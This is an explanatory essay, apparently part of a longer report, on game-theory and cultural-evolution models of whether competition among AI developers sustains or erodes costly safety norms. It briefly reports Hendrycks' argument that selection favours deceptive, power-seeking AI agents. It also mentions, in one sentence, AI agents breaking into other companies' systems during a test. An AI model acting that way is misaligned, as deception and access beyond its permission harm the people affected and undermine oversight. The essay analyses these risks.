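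People may still be selective about which norms they enforce. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* describes a later experiment whose finding is given in the title. The players in the losing game may have thought they were punishing defection, because contributing to a common pool looks generous even when the pool destroys money. The most likely bad norm among AI developers is therefore one that looks responsible, such as an expensive audit that finds nothing. Companies might criticise a rival for dropping the audit and feel they were defending safety.

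### How a norm tips

An invented industry of five developers that keep a safety norm can illustrate the two equilibria. A developer that breaks the norm saves 3 but loses 1 for each other developer that punishes it. No developer punishes itself, so the loss depends on whether the violator is one of the punishers.

| Developers that punish | Gain from a breach by a punisher | Gain from a breach by a non-punisher |
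|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | no non-punishers |
| 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | +1 |
| 1 | +3 | +2 |
| 0 | no punishers | +3 |

When all five developers punish breaches, a developer that breaks the norm saves 3 but loses 4 to punishment, so the norm holds. If one developer stops punishing, the other four each face only three punishers and are indifferent between keeping the norm and breaking it. If a second stops, each of the three remaining punishers would gain 1 by breaking it. If one of them does, and then stops punishing others for doing the same, only two punishers are left, and every developer still keeping the norm gains by breaking it. The industry can therefore go from full compliance to none after two developers stop punishing breaches, even if neither has broken the norm itself.

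Restoring the norm is harder. Once nobody punishes, a single developer that starts again imposes a loss of only 1 on a breach worth 3, which is too little to deter anyone. If four developers punish, the fifth would lose by breaking the norm, but all five must punish before every developer would lose by breaking it. A developer might reasonably refuse to go first, since punishing alone would deter nobody.

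Second-order free riding makes it likely that at least one developer will stop monitoring the others. If monitoring lowers each developer's payoff by 0.2 a year, the first to stop gains 0.2 a year, and the norm may well survive. But all five have the same incentive to stop, and the norm fails if more than one does.

Conformity can help the norm survive exits. After one exit, the four remaining punishers are exactly indifferent between complying and breaching, so even the slightest tendency to follow the majority keeps them complying. After two exits, the punishment offsets two thirds of what a breach saves, and by Henrich and Boyd's formula α would have to be above 0.25 to make up the rest. That is a lot of conformity, but half of what a norm without punishment would need.

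Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran an experiment with a similar structure. Ten students at a time played ten rounds. Each round, they could pay up to 50 cents into a fund that the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. If one student paid nothing and the rest paid in full, the free rider gained 90 cents and the others gained 40 each. Each student who chose to punish took 10 cents from every free rider, so four punishers could reduce a lone free rider's gain to 50 cents, the amount each student would have gained if everyone had paid in full. Each group passed on written advice to the next, or some of its members came back to play again.

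When punishing was free, about eight of the ten students punished. At 1 cent a round, punishment died away over several groups and then returned in all four series. In the last groups of each series, an average of 4.2 students punished, almost exactly the number needed. At 2 cents punishment stayed low, and at 5 cents it rose for a while and fell back. Students paid this charge whether or not anyone had cheated, so it is more like a fee for monitoring others than a fee for punishing them. One or two cents is tiny compared with the 50 cents at stake, so the experiment supports the claim that punishment is fragile when it has a fixed cost. But contributions stayed fairly high at 2 cents even though few students punished. Students could also send each other messages, which may have done much to keep contributions up.

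### From large populations to five companies

These models describe many groups, or many people learning from one another over generations. Frontier developers are few, and their managers can work out the consequences of a breach instead of copying whoever did well last time. Conformity may still matter to them, because a company can more easily defend a practice to its board, its customers or a court if its competitors do the same. But three companies make a majority of five, so the majority can change when one company changes its mind.

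Having few developers does make enforcement easier in some ways. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* notes that the effort of tracking everyone's reputation rises steeply with group size. Five companies can follow one another's releases closely, although they can't see each other's internal tests. Punishing may also benefit the punisher. In the table of developers A and B, an untested release lowered the other developer's payoff by 2 units on average. A developer that could prevent one with a rebuke that lowered its own payoff by 1 would be better off, even if it would rather someone else did the rebuking.

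*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) generalizes this argument. In its simulations, agents who had been punished for free riding cooperated afterwards whenever their punisher was present, so the punisher benefited. Punishment and cooperation both evolved in groups of 5 to 25, without competition between groups. If that is the right model, the second-order problem is much less serious for a small industry than the 2003 simulation would suggest. However, the model assumes that being punished leaves an agent worse off than cooperating does, and it doesn't let free riders punish cooperators.

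That omission matters in a small industry. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), experiments with sixteen groups found that participants commonly punished contributors, in some places enough to cancel out the benefits of punishment. Other experiments found that cooperators punish less when their targets can hit back, and that cooperation then breaks down. Abbink's players did not know who had punished them, and Baum and Richerson's students were also anonymous, but an AI company that publicly criticises a rival is not protected by anonymity.

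One remedy is for people to signal first that they are willing to punish, and to go ahead only if enough others signal too. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models this arrangement. In the model, nobody has to punish alone, and the total burden of punishing an offender falls as more people join in. Five companies could arrange this more easily than five thousand people, but they would also notice more quickly if one of them failed to signal.

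A norm is also more exposed to chance when there are few developers. Suppose there are fifty instead of five, with punishments scaled down so that the total penalty for a breach is still 4 when everyone punishes. The norm then reaches its tipping point when a thirteenth developer stops punishing, because only then would any of the others gain from a breach. If each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving up punishment in a given year, the norm reaches its tipping point within the year about 8 per cent of the time with five developers and about 0.1 per cent of the time with fifty. The larger industry reaches that point when a smaller share of its members stop punishing, 26 per cent rather than 40 per cent. But in the smaller industry, 40 per cent is only two companies, and a change of chief executive or a bad quarter at each could be enough to make them stop.

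## Does competition between AI developers select for or against safety?

Competition between companies favors practices that help the company that follows them, including cooperative ones. An engineer who spends an afternoon checking a colleague's code falls behind on their own project, but the company gets a product with fewer faults. Companies where most engineers do this should outgrow companies where few do, so the habit can last even though it slightly holds back each engineer.

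A company that withholds a dangerous model is in the same position among companies as the engineer is within a company. Competition between companies works against such restraint, and only competition between larger groups could favor it.

| Practice | Who bears the cost | Who gains | Effect of competition between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers check one another's code | The engineer | The company | Favors it |
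| A company makes its product more reliable | The company | The company and its customers | Favors it |
| Companies pay for shared safety research | Each company | The whole industry | Works against it |
| A company withholds a dangerous model | The company | Everyone, including rivals | Works against it |

Farmers and fishers face the same problem. Kline, Waring and Salerno (2017), in *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science*, illustrate it with certified coffee. A grower who stops clearing forest while the neighbors continue has higher costs and may go out of business, and the careful practice then disappears too. A certificate can reverse this if buyers pay more for certified coffee. But a certified grower can earn even more by secretly returning to the old methods while still charging the higher price, so somebody has to monitor the members and enforce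 the rules. Some producers skip certification and just print "sustainable" on the label.

### More trust inside competing firms

Some evidence suggests that competition between firms makes the people inside them more cooperative. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, looked for this effect in three sets of survey data and a laboratory game. Their measure was a standard survey question that asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful.

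The study first compared 614 American workers in different industries. It measured competition by the share of an industry's sales made by firms outside the 50 largest, which was 87 per cent for used-car dealers and about 1 per cent for chocolate makers. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, the proportion of workers who trusted others was 1.9 points higher, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. By that estimate, the proportion would be about 16 points higher among used-car dealers than among chocolate makers.

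People who trust others may choose different jobs, so Francois and colleagues also looked at changes over time. From the mid-1970s, American states let in banks from other states, at different dates. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust barely changed for three years after a state's reform and then began to rise. The estimated effect was 1.6 percentage points a year.

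The German data cover the same workers at five-year intervals. In about a quarter of the 9,103 observations, the worker had changed industry. Workers' trust tended to rise when they moved to a more competitive industry and fall when they moved to a less competitive one. Among those who stayed in the same industry, trust hardly changed on average.

In the laboratory game in Paris, researchers put people in pairs and gave each player €10 a round. Whatever the two players paid into a common pool grew by half, and they shared it equally, so each euro paid in returned only 75 cents to the person who paid it. Players changed partners after each of the 19 rounds. The median contribution began at around €2 and fell below €1. In a second version, a pair received its pool only if it had paid in at least as much as a rival pair. The median contribution started just under €5 and then stayed above €6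 until the last round. Afterwards, 67 per cent of these players gave a trusting answer to the survey question, compared with 51 per cent of players in the first version.

Contributions rose because competition made it in a player's own interest to cooperate with a partner, as long as the others were contributing too. Suppose all four players in two rival pairs pay in their full €10. Each pool grows to €30, and each player receives €15. If there were no rival pair, a player who paid in €9 instead would end up 25 cents better off. With a rival pair, that player's pair falls behind and loses its pool, and the player is left with €1. Selection played no part in the rise, because no pair grew, died out or served as a model for a new one. The survey studies also did not follow individual firms to find out whether the more trusting ones survived longer. The four results fit cultural group selection,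 but they also fit the simpler explanation that people cooperate when their group has something to lose.

In either case, people cooperated with their colleagues. In the game, when a pair outbid its rivals, the rivals got nothing from their pool. Staff at an AI company who trust one another will probably share findings sooner and admit mistakes, which helps with safety, but they will also release the next model faster. Francois et al. did not measure whether anyone held back for a competitor's sake.

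But they also found that players became more trusting when they saw high contributions from a rival pair, by as much as when the contributions came from their own partner. This trust could help two developers who would each run a test if they believed the other would. It would not help two in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by skipping the test whatever the other does. All the pairs in Paris competed on equal terms, and the effect may depend on that. Francois (2021), in *Competition and Trust*, registered a follow-up experiment in which some pairs would start with a handicap of 10 or 50 per cent, and conjectured that a handicap could weaken the effect. A developer that is well behind in money and computing power is in a similar position to a handicapped pair.

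### How Maine's blueberry growers came to tax themselves

Rivalry between industries can help produce something that competing firms would not pay for on their own. *Cultural evolution and US agricultural institutions* (Hanes and Waring, 2017) compares two crises in Maine's wild blueberry industry.

In 1923 maggots infested Maine's berry crop, and other states threatened to ban it. The state's canners adopted a new way of sorting berries that was slow and expensive and crushed some good fruit. But a canner that used it could label its cans as inspected and take sales from those that didn't, and by 1929 almost all of them had adopted it, even though there was no penalty for holdouts. Growers could burn their fields to control the flies, but the flies returned from neighboring fields unless those were burned in the same year. For some growers, matching their neighbors meant burning a year early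 or late and losing part of a crop, and coordinated burning did not become widespread until the 1970s.

The second crisis came in 1944, when armyworms helped cut the harvest from 17 million bushels to 3.5 million. Growers in New Jersey and Michigan had established a taller, cultivated kind of blueberry, and people in Maine blamed them for two years of low prices. That December, the dean of agriculture at the University of Maine brought together about 40 people from the industry, including packing companies and cooperatives that competed bitterly with one another. A large majority supported a research farm and a tax on their own industry to fund the research. The state legislature soon passed both in a bill that took much of its wording from a 1913 law for potato and wheat growers.

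The tax worked like a costly norm, because each business paid immediately and the whole industry benefited later. Hanes and Waring conclude that selection had shifted from individual businesses in 1923 to the whole industry in 1944. Maine's growers were all losing ground to growers elsewhere, so they had a reason to help one another but not their competitors in New Jersey. A tax that mainly benefited people outside the industry would have given Maine no advantage over New Jersey.

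This is only one industry, and several things changed at once. Armyworms ate the leaves as well, so the plants needed a year or two to recover, and growers had learned in the 1920s what research could do for them. Hard times alone had not been enough. When a small federal laboratory closed in 1932, prices had fallen by three quarters. Leading canners asked the university and then the legislature to take the laboratory over, but neither the university nor the state had money to spare. Hanes and Waring also concede that people can foresee a shared problem and agree on a remedy without waiting for less cooperative groups to fail. The copied bill is unusually good evidence that an institution passed from one industry to another, but it is not evidence that industries with research farms outgrew those without.

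AI developers might pay for shared safety research for similar reasons if an accident at one company would drive customers away from all of them. But they would find it harder to keep the benefit within the group, because any developer can use a published method for making a model safer. A study of Maine's wild blueberries was probably of limited use to New Jersey growers, who grew a different plant. When research helps both kinds of blueberry grower, such as research on fungal diseases that attack both crops, their associations now fund it together, partly because both compete with other fruit.

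### Only one planet

This process cannot extend cooperation to humanity as a whole, because humanity has no rival. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) make this argument about climate change and other global environmental problems in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*.

They claim that competition between groups has driven human cultural evolution over the long run, and that rules for managing a resource usually emerge only within an existing society at least as large as the resource. For example, nations fine polluters at home far more readily than they fine one another. Rules for managing a whole planet would therefore have to evolve among many societies, each spanning its own planet, so that those that managed theirs well could outlast or teach the others. "The problem is we have only one patch," they write. The nations and companies on Earth compete for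 its resources, and this competition favors those that use them up faster.

The argument applies at least as well to an AI catastrophe that would reach everyone, because it would leave no unaffected group whose precautions others could copy. Developers can still learn from smaller accidents, but only about dangers that first appear on a small scale.

Waring and colleagues expect the problem to be worse among companies than among nations. They count about 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average, and some 200 nations, with a generation time of around 250 years. Selection has more chances to act on companies, because more than twelve generations of them pass for each generation of nations. Nations also hold territory, so a nation that ruins its own farmland suffers for it, while a company can often leave the damage behind. The same is true of AI developers, since most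 of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. But the argument from numbers doesn't apply to them, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. One failure or merger can decide which practices survive, and developers copying each other probably matters more than developers going out of business.

Barrett and Armstrong (2023) argue in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* that cultural evolution can trap groups in practices that leave everyone worse off, such as arms races, although it has often found solutions by itself and some people hope it will again. Selection cannot get groups out of these traps because it rewards whoever does best under the existing conditions. Barrett and Armstrong conclude that people have to change those conditions deliberately.

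Waring and colleagues accept much of this and qualify their pessimism accordingly. Their models leave out foresight, and global rules exist. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on climate change. They think people would have to build such institutions despite selection between groups. They suggest changing what competition rewards, through treaties between nations and measures such as carbon taxes for companies.

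A signed treaty is evidence that countries can adopt global rules, but not that they will follow them when compliance becomes expensive. The one-planet argument rules out only one way for restraint to evolve, in which careful worlds replace careless ones. Even with one planet, a developer can keep a safety norm because customers pay for it or because breaking it brings a penalty.

### Who does the selecting?

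If people design norms on purpose, it is fair to ask whether selection explains anything about them. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, argues that people seem to evaluate their group's norms and redesign them to suit their own interests, rather than simply adopting them. Executives and their lawyers do this when they write a safety policy.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI systems because they meet its three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals, and he thinks these agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, even if nobody wants them to be. He points out that the field has already moved from programs that people could inspect to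 neural networks whose abilities are very hard to predict.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds are now gentle. What evolves depends on who decides which individuals reproduce, and on what those people want. So far, people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs. They also note that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because passengers, regulators and courts made safety profitable. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate. It has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators will struggle to list in advance the ways it could fail, and engineers understand much less about how it works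 inside.

Their disagreement is about whether AI systems will turn out selfish, but part of it applies to the companies, because safety practices also differ between developers, persist from year to year and spread at different rates. Customers, investors, job applicants and officials do most of the selecting, and they do it deliberately, so competition can select for or against safety. Testing would spread if hospitals bought only models that an outside laboratory had tested, but not if buyers looked only at price and benchmark scores.

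Competition between AI developers differs from breeding in two ways, and both make safety harder to select for. First, a breeder controls a whole kennel, but nobody chooses on behalf of the whole AI industry. Each buyer and investor chooses for their own reasons, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a market can produce results that none of the participants intended. More intelligence does not solve this. In the earlier table of developers A and B, both managers can foresee that they will end up with 6 instead of 7, and both still skip the test. Second, a dog cannot influence what its breeder wants, but a company can advertise to its customers and lobby its regulators. It can also improve its safety reports without improving its safety, like the producers who print "sustainable" on the label.

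Deliberate choice explains well how a safety norm begins, but selection has more influence on how long it lasts. If an agreement slows its members' growth and nothing offsets that, their share of the industry will shrink each year, however wise its drafters were.

### Five conditions for a norm to last

The models and cases so far suggest five conditions under which competition is less likely to destroy a costly safety norm.

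The first condition, which follows from the Price equation, is that groups must differ and stay different. Judging a real case therefore starts with identifying the groups, which might be companies, certified and uncertified producers, or countries. The next step is to check whether some groups kept the norm while others did not, and whether the difference lasted as staff and ideas moved between them. If everyone in an industry behaves alike, selection between groups cannot sustain its norms, and they have to depend on something else, such as law.

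Safer groups must also gain from being safer. Evidence of this would be higher prices, more customers, cheaper insurance or better recruits that result from the safety norm itself. A rich company may be careful because it can afford to be, in which case its success caused its caution. Timing can help show which came first. For example, Maine's canners were in trouble when they began sorting their fruit, and the complaints stopped afterwards.

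For a norm to hold, breaches have to be visible to someone who can respond. In the earlier example of five developers, a breach saves a company 3, and the other four together take away 4. If they notice only half of all breaches, the expected penalty is 2, so a company still gains by cheating. To deter it, they have to catch more than three quarters of breaches. Judging whether an actual norm will hold therefore requires knowing who would find out that a company had skipped a test, and how soon. A rule about what a company publishes is much easier to check than a rule about what happens inside its laboratory.

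Punishment must deter the offender without putting much burden on whoever carries it out. Deterrence depends on how much a breach saves compared with what companies have actually lost when caught, and those losses may be far smaller than the penalties the written rules allow. The burden depends on who does the punishing. Rivals can fail to punish one another because each leaves the job to others or fears retaliation, and a paid inspector or a public authority avoids much of this problem.

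Finally, outsiders who ignore the norm must not be able to enter the market easily. Suppose the members of an agreement hold 99 per cent of a market and grow by 20 per cent a year, while a newcomer that skips their precautions starts with 1 per cent and doubles in size every year. The newcomer will hold half the market after about nine years, even if no member breaks the agreement. Whether this condition is met depends on what an entrant needs, such as money, equipment, a license or access to customers, and whether anyone can refuse it to those who ignore the norm. Such barriers also protect established companies from competitors that follow the norm, so an industry's support for them is weak evidence that it cares about safety.

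The blueberry tax of 1944 can serve as a trial run.

| Condition | Maine's blueberry tax |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between groups | Probably met. One state's law covered Maine's growers and did not cover their rivals. |
| Gains for safer groups | Plausible. Research promised larger harvests, but Hanes and Waring had no exact figures for costs and benefits. In this case the gain came from better farming, not from safety. |
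| Visible breaches | Probably met. Officials can notice an unpaid tax. |
| Cheap and effective punishment | Probably met. The state could enforce the tax, so no grower had to confront a neighbor. |
| No easy entry for outsiders | Partly met. Wild blueberries are a commercial crop only in Maine and maritime Canada, but growers elsewhere could sell the taller kind. |

The five conditions can partly substitute for one another. If safety is profitable enough, nobody needs to punish breaches, and a strictly enforced law can preserve a norm in an industry where all the companies behave alike. A norm can therefore survive when one condition is missing, though meeting four of the five does not guarantee that it will.

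The five conditions could be wrong. A costly norm that survived for decades among companies that could break it without being detected or punished, and that gained nothing by keeping it, would count heavily against them. A norm that collapsed while all five conditions held would too. The order of events is also evidence. If a norm failed because breaches became harder to detect or punishment became weaker, that change should have come before companies began to abandon the norm.

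## What do models and experiments on AI races show?

A race model is a mathematical model in which developers trade speed against safety while competing for a prize. Researchers use such models because nobody can rerun the real competition under different rules. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

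A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### Why more rivals can mean more danger

Suppose no team knows how capable it or any other team is. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. The chance of disaster if it wins also rises, but each of n equal teams wins only one race in n, so the expected harm from lowering safety falls as the number of teams rises. The gain and the expected harm balance when every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1.

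The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2. With this range, dropping every precaution makes up for half the capability gap between the strongest possible team and the weakest.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
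| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger because a team that has it can see when cutting corners would help it win. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it has to take enough risk to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, so with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it takes a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell whether a race is close, so they choose their precautions for an average race.

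More competitors usually make a race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then take the most risk, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The usual pattern also appears in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts it towards speed.

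Armstrong's finding about knowledge seems to contradict the condition that breaches of a norm must be visible because the model assumes that teams choose their safety level only once. They can therefore use knowledge only to cut precautions more precisely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Secrecy then makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival finds out and responds. Real developers make decisions for every model and can react to what they learn, so knowing what rivals are doing probably helps sustain restraint more than Armstrong's model implies. A developer that finds a rival close behind may still be tempted to hurry.

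### A race for a large prize

In Armstrong's model, teams calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models which practice spreads when developers copy whoever is doing better. Developers race in pairs, and a safe developer needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe developer skips precautions and works s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds. In each round the two share a market benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds, and a safe developer pays a safety cost, c. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the payoffs from one round are as follows:

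| Payoff per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

A developer earns more in each round by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Unlike in the earlier example of developers A and B, two unsafe developers also earn more per round than two safe ones, because they split the same market without paying for precautions. Any reason to be safe must therefore come from what happens over the whole race.

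Whoever finishes first wins a prize, B, and developers who finish together split it. A developer that was unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p, and one that was unsafe half the time loses everything with half that probability. Averaged over the rounds each developer takes, the payoffs for the whole race are:

| Average payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | B/2W + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
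| **Unsafe** | (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p)(sB/2W + b/2) |

The prize counts s times as much for an unsafe developer because that developer can win it in fewer rounds. The full model also includes a chance that unsafe work is discovered, in which case the developer earns nothing from the market in that round.

If the prize is large enough, everything without a B in it is too small to matter. Two safe developers then get B/2W each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)sB/2W each. Safety is better for both when 1 > s(1 − p), or

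p > 1 − 1/s

Selection depends on a different comparison. Han and colleagues call a practice favored if a single developer that adopts it is more likely to convert a population of the other kind than the reverse. In a large population, this holds for the practice that pays better on average against a mixture of half safe and half unsafe rivals. A safe developer gets B/2W from a safe rival and practically nothing from an unsafe one, which takes the whole prize. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p)sB/W from a safe rival and (1 − p)sB/2W from an unsafe one. Adding up each side and dividing by B/2W gives 1 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or

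p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers would all be better off if everyone developed safely, but copying successful developers leads them to develop unsafely. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. The next table shows the payoffs for a prize worth 100 per round, leaving out the market benefit and the cost of precautions.

| Disaster risk, p | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
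|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |

The dilemma zone contains two different problems. At a risk of 0.5, a developer whose rival is safe gets 75 by being unsafe and 50 by being safe, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rival's promise to be safe would not help. At 0.7, the same developer gets only 45 by being unsafe, so it would rather stay safe as long as its rival does. This preference changes at p = 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67. Between there and 0.78, safety sustains itself once it is common, and selection works against it only because a developer that is safe alone loses the whole prize. A lone safe developer still loses the prize at 0.9, so an industry of unsafe developers could stay unsafe for a long time before enough of them happened to switch to safety.

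A smaller speed advantage barely lowers the level of risk at which selection starts to favor safety. Suppose precautions take six weeks of every year, so that an unsafe developer works 1.13 times as fast. The lower threshold falls to 0.12, but the upper one is still 0.71, and it never drops below two thirds, however small the advantage. The winner takes everything, so finishing a day early is worth almost as much as finishing a year early. If latecomers kept part of the market, a small delay would be less of a disadvantage, and selection would favor safety at lower levels of risk.

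Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone by raising its upper threshold. With N developers, a safe one shares the prize only if all the others are safe too, and the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. With s = 1.5, the upper threshold rises to 0.88 for three developers and 0.94 for five, while the lower threshold stays at 0.33. This result is consistent with Armstrong's model in most cases, although the reasoning behind the two models differs.

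Below the lower threshold, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would be harmful, because developers gain more from speed than they lose through disasters. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. In the row for a risk of 0.2, two developers each get 10 more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. If the average harm to the public from disasters exceeds 20, in the same units, safety is better for society even though neither developer would choose it. Counting harm to outsiders lowers the level of risk above which safety is better for society, but does not change the level above which selection favors safety. The dilemma zone for a technology that could harm millions of people is therefore much wider than the formulas suggest.

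It is also hard to tell where a real industry stands because, as Han (2023) acknowledges in *Evolutionary game theory*, data on the risks and gains are usually missing early in a technology's development. Han describes later versions of the model that add sanctions and voluntary safety agreements.

### Why reciprocity fails in a short race

Han and colleagues included a third kind of developer, which starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. Such reciprocity might let four or five companies keep a norm without group selection. But when the prize is large, adding this developer doesn't change either threshold, because a reciprocator falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round and can't catch up by matching its speed afterwards.

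Detection does not change the thresholds either, because a developer caught cutting corners loses only its share of one round's market, 2 or 2.4 in the example, while the prize is worth 100 a round. The result was the same when Han and colleagues had the developer earn nothing from the market for many rounds after being caught. A penalty deters a developer only if it reduces the developer's chance of winning or the value of winning.

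If the prize is so distant that the yearly market matters more, reciprocity works much better. With the same values for b and c and no detection, selection favors reciprocators over unsafe developers once p is above 0.25. But two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones until p reaches 0.5, so the dilemma is reversed for risks between 0.25 and 0.5, and developers end up more careful than is good for their own profits.

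The kind of race AI companies are in therefore matters a great deal, and they may disagree about which kind it is. A company that sells subscriptions to several generations of models will face the same rivals again and could lose a lot from a bad year. One that expects the first superhuman system to end the competition has little reason to care what happens afterwards. A norm could thus weaken because developers come to believe the race is nearly over, even if the dangers and penalties have not changed.

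### When the disaster strikes everyone

In the main version of the model, only the unsafe developer suffers from its disaster, which fits a failed product or a ruinous lawsuit but not a catastrophe. Han and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the disaster also destroys some or all of the safe rival's earnings. For a large prize, the thresholds stayed the same because the safe developer had already lost the prize and had only its small market earnings left to lose.

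This result is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on the bystander having little to lose. The model leaves out a real company's existing business and its employees' lives outside work.

In a long race, safe behavior spreads less easily when a disaster also hurts the rival of the developer that caused it. Reciprocators have the advantage only when the risk of disaster is above 0.25 if it hurts only the developer that caused it, or above 0.5 if it hurts the rival equally. Developers in this model copy whoever is ahead, and a disaster that hurts careful and careless developers equally does not put the careful ones ahead.

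Whether developers do better by planning ahead depends on what they compare. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because every player would bear the loss from a catastrophe, that loss cancels out when a player chooses between moving and waiting, leaving only the fear that a rival will move first. This reasoning fits a developer that believes the dangerous system will be built anyway. But a developer whose restraint would make the catastrophe less likely has a reason to hold back, even if everyone shares the loss.

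Fudenberg and Koh model that second situation. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm weighs this risk against the growth it would give up by slowing to the pace of safety research.

In an invented example, a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 40 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 20 per cent, while safety research advances at half of full speed. If both firms slow down to match safety research, each gives up about 10 percentage points of profit growth a year, half of the difference between 40 and 20. If only one slows down, it gives up about 20 points, half of 40. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas can be applied to this example by assuming that the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever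 capability is ahead of safety. If that risk is below 10 per cent, firms that start level cannot sustain restraint. Between 10 and 20 per cent, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Above 20 per cent, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing at all times is no longer stable.

Secrecy narrows the range of conditions in which restraint can last. If the firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year and a new model stays hidden until its release, restraint survives a delay of up to about three years between building and releasing a model when the yearly risk is 15 per cent, but only about six months when it is 11 per cent. This calculation treats unreleased models as harmless, but real ones can do harm, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into other companies during a test.

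Shared danger can therefore restrain two profit-seeking firms, but only if they foresee it and it is large compared with the growth they would sacrifice. If firms imitate each other instead of forecasting, the danger doesn't restrain them before a disaster happens. Frontier developers do try to forecast, but a company that tends to promote people who are optimistic about risk may act much like one that doesn't forecast at all.

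### Companies with unequal influence

In Han's model, any developer may race against any other and copy it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed up to about a thousand simulated developers on networks. Each developer raced only against those it was linked to, added up its payoffs from those races, and sometimes copied a linked developer that was doing better. The paper kept only two strategies, always safe and always unsafe.

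The results hardly changed when every developer had the same number of links, as on a square grid. But when a few hubs had very many links and most developers had few, unsafe development became less common across much of the dilemma zone for a large prize, especially if a developer's neighbors were also linked to each other. The zone became smaller, though part of it remained.

A likely explanation is that neighbors copy a hub's behavior, which then changes the hub's own payoff. Hubs take part in more races than anyone else, so their total payoffs are high and others copy them. At a disaster risk of 0.5, an unsafe hub gets 75 from each race with a safe neighbor, but only 37.5 once that neighbor becomes unsafe too. A safe hub gets 50 from each race with a neighbor that has copied it.

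Cimpeanu and colleagues then made the most connected developers, the hubs, permanently safe, one after another. Safety rose steeply as they converted the hubs and more slowly as they converted developers with fewer links. In long races, converting only the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe. This happened even where the other developers would have earned more by taking risks.

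The benefit of hubs nearly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links. That adjustment makes sense because a real company needs more staff and computing power for each additional race, so competing in twenty markets doesn't earn it twenty times as much from the same effort.

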